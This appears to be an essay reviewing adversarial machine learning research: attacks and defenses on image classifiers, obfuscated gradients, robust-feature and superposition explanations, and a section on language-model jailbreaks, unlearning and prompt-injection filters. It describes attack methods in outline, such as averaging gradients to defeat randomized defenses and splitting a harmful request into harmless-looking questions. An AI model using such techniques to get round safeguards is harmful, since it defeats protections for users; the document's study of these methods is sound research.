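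The value of a new case depends on what people already know. Spring thinks most cases are useful when there is no theory of a phenomenon. Once there is one, a new case helps if it challenges part of the theory or confirms an important prediction that has little evidence. So the attack on medical images by Finlayson and colleagues was worth fairly little as a case, because specialists would have predicted it. Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition was worth more, because it challenged what other researchers expected.

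Spring was writing about computer security in general. An attack on a classifier often provides slightly more evidence than a case study, because researchers usually run it on hundreds or thousands of inputs and so learn how often it works on that classifier. They don't learn how many of the classifiers in use would fail in the same way, or how often anyone would try the attack. They can't learn this from a long series of successful attacks either, because researchers choose targets they expect to break and rarely publish failures.

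Spring adds that fields built on case studies eventually also need controlled experiments. Research on adversarial examples has some, and researchers have learned more about causes from them than from further demonstrations.

### Three influential results

Before Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, many researchers used custom rules for choosing which pixels to change. These rules fooled ordinary networks but were hard to adapt to a network with a defense. Carlini and Wagner mainly argued that people should test networks with gradient descent, the method of small repeated steps already used to train them. Their attack showed that defensive distillation didn't work, contrary to what people had believed, and it improved how people evaluate defenses, but it didn't explain why adversarial examples exist.

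Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, considers that paper's attack too complicated. By default it took up to 200,000 gradient steps on a single image, because it repeated a 10,000-step search 20 times to tune its settings. Each refinement improved the results by only about 5%. A later paper introduced projected gradient descent, which takes plain gradient steps and moves the image back within the allowed change whenever it exceeds it. This method was simpler, worked well enough, and became the usual choice. Carlini also regrets discussing only small pixel changes, when real attackers can often make large ones, and overlooking research on adversarial machine learning from before 2014.

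Euro S&P, the first conference to review the paper, rejected it for having "no real insights", but five years after publication it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Carlini distrusts citation counts too, because the attack papers that introduced return-oriented programming and two standard ways of breaking ciphers have fewer citations, though he considers each of them about 100 times as important. Neither reviewers' opinions nor citation counts can safely replace checking what a paper taught people.

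Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 study of obfuscated gradients did more to explain why defenses fail. It found that the seven defenses it broke, fully or partly, had all made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Some included a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient pointed somewhere different each time, or ran the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or became enormous. An attacker could get around the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The two defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training.

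This diagnosis also proved predictive, since most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke two years later had the same flaw. But it didn't give researchers a reliable way to spot the flaw in their own work, or give attackers a single method that would break every defense.

The third result came from asking why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If each network had its own random flaws, an attack on one shouldn't work on another trained separately. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks had learned the same real patterns. Some of these patterns help predict the correct label but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them.

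Their definitions make this precise. Suppose there are two classes, cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1). A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

which means that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ that the threat model allows:

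average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose the shape of the ears gives an average of 0.8, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.2. The average under attack is still 0.6, so the feature is robust. A faint texture might give an average of 0.3, but if an attacker can shift it by 1.0, the average under attack is −0.7. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy on unaltered photographs, so an attacker can make the network misclassify a photograph by altering the texture.

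Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training data. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen label, then gave it that label in a new training set. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network called it a cat, then labeled "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabeled. A new network trained on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. The visible shapes had almost nothing to do with the labels, so the network must have learned to recognize cats from real information in the tiny changes.

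In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build images that contained mainly the features it relied on. For each original image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the network's final internal numbers nearly matched those for the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So training data can make a network vulnerable even when the training method is ordinary.

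*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues, shows that networks' reliance on useful but fragile features is one cause of adversarial examples. This accounts for why attacks transfer between networks and corrects the belief that adversarial examples are just random errors. Later work has limited how much the theory explains. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. People may also notice more in adversarial images than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

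Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation, and offer another, based on superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This works because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to "cat" 200 times, for a total of 1.0. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation uses much the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

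Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, makes networks more vulnerable to attack. They used small networks that had to squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody knows how to control superposition directly there. They couldn't measure the overlap directly either, so they estimated it from how well a second network could reconstruct the first one's internal numbers from a few active features. They also think superposition can explain the mislabeled-data result, since a tiny change that activates many overlapping features would still carry traces of useful ones.

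Even this influential explanation therefore remains partial and disputed. Whether attack research deserves credit for it is also debatable. Ilyas and colleagues used attacks to relabel the images and a defense to build the robust ones, but their main contribution was neither an attack nor a defense. Under Zhang's rules, the paper would probably fall into the third group, which the attack-to-defense ratio leaves out.

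### Thousands of papers and poor comparisons

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of explanations. Carlini (2018) published a reading list that linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples by its last update in November 2019. Carlini's full list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697. A research group at Waseda University then trained a classifier on those entries to find new papers, according to the university's *New pages* announcement. By September 1, 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day, for a total of 16,503.

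The newer figure is less certain because the classifier includes any paper it rates at least 40% likely to belong. One paper rated 73% is about detecting a common attack on websites and, judging by its title, may have nothing to do with adversarial examples.

The list also includes more than attacks. Judging by their titles, about eight of the 21 papers from August 2026 with ratings of 96% or more are mainly defenses and seven are mainly attacks. The other six cover both, compare models or study robustness more generally. One of them, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that research on explanations continues too. The sample is tiny and titles can mislead, but it gives no reason to blame attack papers alone for the growth.

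The SoK on black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues provides better evidence that many attack papers added little. They surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers, published or posted from 2014 to 2023, and sorted them into a table with 24 combinations of whether the attacker can query the model, how much each answer reveals, and how much similar data the attacker has. Researchers had proposed no attack for half of these combinations.

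Some of the empty combinations are among the most realistic. An attacker can often collect many images that somewhat resemble the model's training data, but usually can't get images from exactly the same source. Commercial systems also often return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for these conditions. They built a better one, but it usually did worse than an attack that ignored the scores and used only the top label. So even after 164 attacks, people had a poor idea of how to use information that real systems often provide.

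Papers had also compared attacks unfairly. An attack called ODS-RGF, which used four networks the attacker already had to help fool a fifth, needed an average of 1,242 queries per image. The older Square Attack needed 2,317, but it did not use the four networks. Suya and colleagues added them in the simplest way they could. They made adversarial examples for the four networks, tried them on the fifth, and used the Square Attack only on images where that failed. This took 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time. The idea that inspired this combination predates ODS-RGF, so ODS-RGF's developers could have tried it.

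Other rankings depended on an arbitrary stopping point. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps, even if some take much longer per step. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM was almost twice as fast and came out ahead when both ran for the same time. MIDI-FGSM succeeded less than 20% of the time at the usual 40 steps, but reached nearly 80% with more steps.

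These errors matter most for papers whose whole contribution is to improve on an earlier attack. If the comparison is wrong, such a paper may explain and predict nothing, and may mislead attackers and defenders about which method is strongest. Suya and colleagues didn't measure how many of the 164 papers had such faults, so their work shows only that some state-of-the-art claims were wrong.

### How robust image classifiers are now

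If this research had produced a thorough understanding of adversarial examples, it might also have produced robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, robust accuracy rose from about 51% for standard adversarial training in Wong and colleagues' 2020 tests to 74% for Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model and 75% for the best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. The tests weren't identical, but accuracy appears to have risen by about 24 percentage points in six years, and by only about one point in the last two.

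CIFAR-10 is an easy task by current standards, with ten categories and images only 32 pixels on a side. The progress is still real, and the 75% figure is much more believable than the scores many defenses claimed in 2017, because it was measured with four strong attacks that earlier researchers had developed and tested. Their work didn't make the network robust, but it was needed to distinguish the network from one whose gradient was useless to attackers.

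Carlini made a similar assessment in a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Computer-generated images had changed greatly since 2014, while demonstrations of adversarial examples still looked much the same. Undergraduates were still breaking new defenses. But the field had become "really good at knowing how to evaluate correctly, if you try hard". Carlini asked for more work on both attacks and defenses for practical systems.

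Carlini was most surprised by a defense result that came largely from outside the field. Researchers had improved certified robustness on ImageNet with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Randomized smoothing adds noise to images, so removing that noise well helps the classifier. In the talk, Carlini compared one diffusion model with six years of research on training robust networks. If advances in image generation can improve robustness that much, the number of attack or defense papers may not be what limits progress.

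### Language models and the claim of no progress

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., ICML 2026) argues that the situation is worse for language models. It says the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warns that another ten years of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

Researchers can easily check whether a classifier has mislabeled a photograph, but judging whether a language model's answer is harmful is much harder. For example, a model asked to repeat dangerous text from the prompt may give a forbidden answer that tells the user nothing new. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. A defense that filters answers in much the same way as the judge scores them can get a nearly perfect score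 while missing the harmful answers that the judge also misses.

Finding the worst attack is also harder because text doesn't allow the tiny steps that gradient attacks take on images, and people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Rando and colleagues also discuss models that are supposed to stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. An attacker on an image classifier can change only the input, but here the attacker can also change the model's weights, which are often about 1,000 times as numerous as the numbers in the input. A tester therefore has many more settings to get right, and a failed attack is even weaker evidence that the defense works.

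Machine unlearning is a problem that became less well defined. It originally meant making a model behave as if it had never seen a particular record. Researchers could state exactly what success meant, and they had exact solutions. For language models, the task is often to remove a subject, such as knowledge useful for bioweapons, while keeping biology and virology. Many texts contribute to the knowledge being removed, and nobody can specify exactly what it includes.

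One of four opposing views that Rando and colleagues consider is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could define a toy version of jailbreaking, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. This view reasonably explains the difficulty, but it doesn't show that anyone is solving the real problems. Rando and colleagues reply, in effect, that people who can't make progress on small, exact problems are unlikely to do so on large, vague ones.

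A language model can explain how to build a bomb in many ways, and an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking questions. This weakens the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images because a model should never give that explanation, whereas a classifier has to say "cat" for some images and not for others. Researchers have tried to detect unwanted behavior from a model's internal activations. They tried similar detectors on adversarial images, but later attacks defeated those detectors.

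Some people think companies can reduce the risk enough with several layers of filters, even without a complete solution. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but worry that complicated, secret systems prevent proper testing. A company can measure such a system and report the results, as Anthropic did for its classifiers, but outsiders still can't repeat most of those tests without the company's help.

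The last opposing view is that newer models are harder to attack, which Rando and colleagues accept may generally be true. They distinguish average attacks, which models now resist better, from the worst ones, against which they see almost no improvement. That distinction is sound, but it leaves out how much work it takes to find the worst attack. The only universal jailbreak that testers found for Anthropic's newer system took nearly four times as long to find as the average one for the older filters. A single jailbreak is very weak evidence of a trend, but if later tests confirm the difference, attackers will have to work much harder, and "no progress" will be too strong a claim even though every system still has a weakness.

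Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to write a paper on adversarial machine learning: to study a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. They don't conclude that people should stop writing attack papers, but they want authors to state which reason applies. A paper about a real danger can be worth publishing even if "harm" has no exact definition. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should address a problem small and exact enough for others to measure progress on. By this standard, there would be no good reason to publish a jailbreak that works on an obsolete model and doesn't help explain why it works.

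### Whether defense papers taught more

Many defense papers also fail to add understanding. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke mostly added no robustness, so a reader who believed the original papers was worse informed than one who hadn't read them. Attack papers are less likely to mislead in this way, because even the second-best attack on a classifier does fool it.

A broken defense can teach people something once somebody explains why it failed. Athalye and colleagues needed a collection of flawed defenses to discover what the flaws had in common. But the explanation came from the people who attacked the defenses, and only because they did the extra work. A flawed defense that nobody tests stays in the literature as a false claim.

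The best defense papers have lasted at least as well as the best attack papers. Adversarial training has survived since 2014, in stronger forms, and it changed how people build robust classifiers. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 theorem about randomized smoothing holds for networks built since, so it counts as a correct prediction about untested systems.

Defenses have also helped explain failures. Ilyas and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network to separate robust features from fragile ones. Gorton and Lewis studied superposition using networks of different robustness that other researchers had trained and released. Scientists often learn what causes something by changing the suspected cause and observing the effect. An attack can show that a network is vulnerable, but researchers need a defense to produce a less vulnerable network for comparison.

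Attack and defense papers both seem to include a few results of lasting value and many with little. These examples are the famous ones, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate for either kind. A false claim of safety usually does more harm than a redundant attack, so replacing weak attacks with equally weak defenses would probably make the literature worse.

### Mapping threats first and putting defenses to use

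Zhang considers two reasons why the field might not need more defense research. The first is that people have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, and defenses built too early may be weak or misleading. Certified robustness, for example, relies on earlier attack research to define the attacks its proofs rule out. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as Du and colleagues did for gradient inversion.

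Zhang replies that this argument no longer fits subjects such as adversarial examples, membership inference and model stealing, which researchers have studied for years. If attack papers led because the field was young, their lead should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew between 2017 and 2022. Zhang therefore accepts the argument for some newer subjects but not for the field as a whole.

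The part about mature subjects is convincing, since few people need another demonstration that an undefended image classifier is vulnerable. The part about the trend is weaker, because the field kept adding new kinds of system. Even if researchers moved from attacks to defenses within every subject, attacks could stay ahead overall as long as new subjects kept appearing. Zhang's yearly totals combine all subjects, so they can't rule this out. Counting attacks and defenses year by year on a single kind of system, such as image classifiers, could help check this.

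The second objection is that researchers have already proposed enough defenses, but these are hard to use. A defense may slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. In federated learning, participants can hide some of their data by rounding the updates they share or leaving out the small ones. Both methods are simple, but engineers have to tune them carefully for each system to avoid degrading the model. Another paper proposing a small variation on either method wouldn't help them much.

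Zhang agrees that this may be the main problem in some areas, and widens the proposal to include engineering, secure hardware, maintaining benchmarks and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang argues that private engineering can't replace published research, because others can't check it or build on it.

How much the second objection matters depends on whether the defenses work. Protecting a chip from someone who measures its electrical signals may well be a problem of cost and manufacturing. But for prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack also beat Google's Model Armor, a filter that is already a product. Turning more such filters into products wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers first need to find a defense that survives serious testing.

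### What would show that a different mix was better

Zhang's counts can show that attacks outnumber defenses, but not that researchers would have learned more with a different balance. That depends on what the field would gain from moving a little more effort from one to the other. Comparing the average attack paper with the average defense paper wouldn't show this gain. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attack papers and 5 of 500 defense papers pass the test for understanding. Both averages are 1%. But if all ten successful attack papers were among the first 200, and the successful defense papers were spread evenly, the next defense paper is much more likely to pass than the next attack paper.

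The comparison should also be based on effort rather than the number of papers. If a good defense paper takes as much time and money as five attack papers, it is the better choice only if people learn more from it than from all five combined.

A funder could run this comparison fairly by choosing several similar, little-studied systems and paying for the same amount of work on each. For a random half of the systems, most of the money would go to attacks, and for the rest, most would go to defenses. A few years later, specialists who didn't take part would each read the work on one system and predict the results of new experiments on it, such as which of two new defenses would survive an adaptive attack, or whether a change in training would make the model more robust. The questions would have to cover both failures and protections, since specialists might do better on whichever one their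 reading had focused on.

If one group got 70% of its predictions right and the other 60%, the funder would need about 350 independent predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Predictions about the same system aren't independent, so in practice the funder would need more predictions, covering more than a handful of systems. The funder could also ask engineers to use each body of work to protect a real system, then pay outsiders to attack the protected systems.

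An easier study could compare topics with different mixes of attack and defense papers, such as certified robustness and black-box attacks. Judges could rate a random sample of papers from each topic against the four conditions for understanding, at least five years after publication. But a topic's difficulty may affect its mix of papers. If defenses are scarce because nobody can find one that works, the topic will have many attacks and little progress, even if funding more defense papers would have changed nothing.
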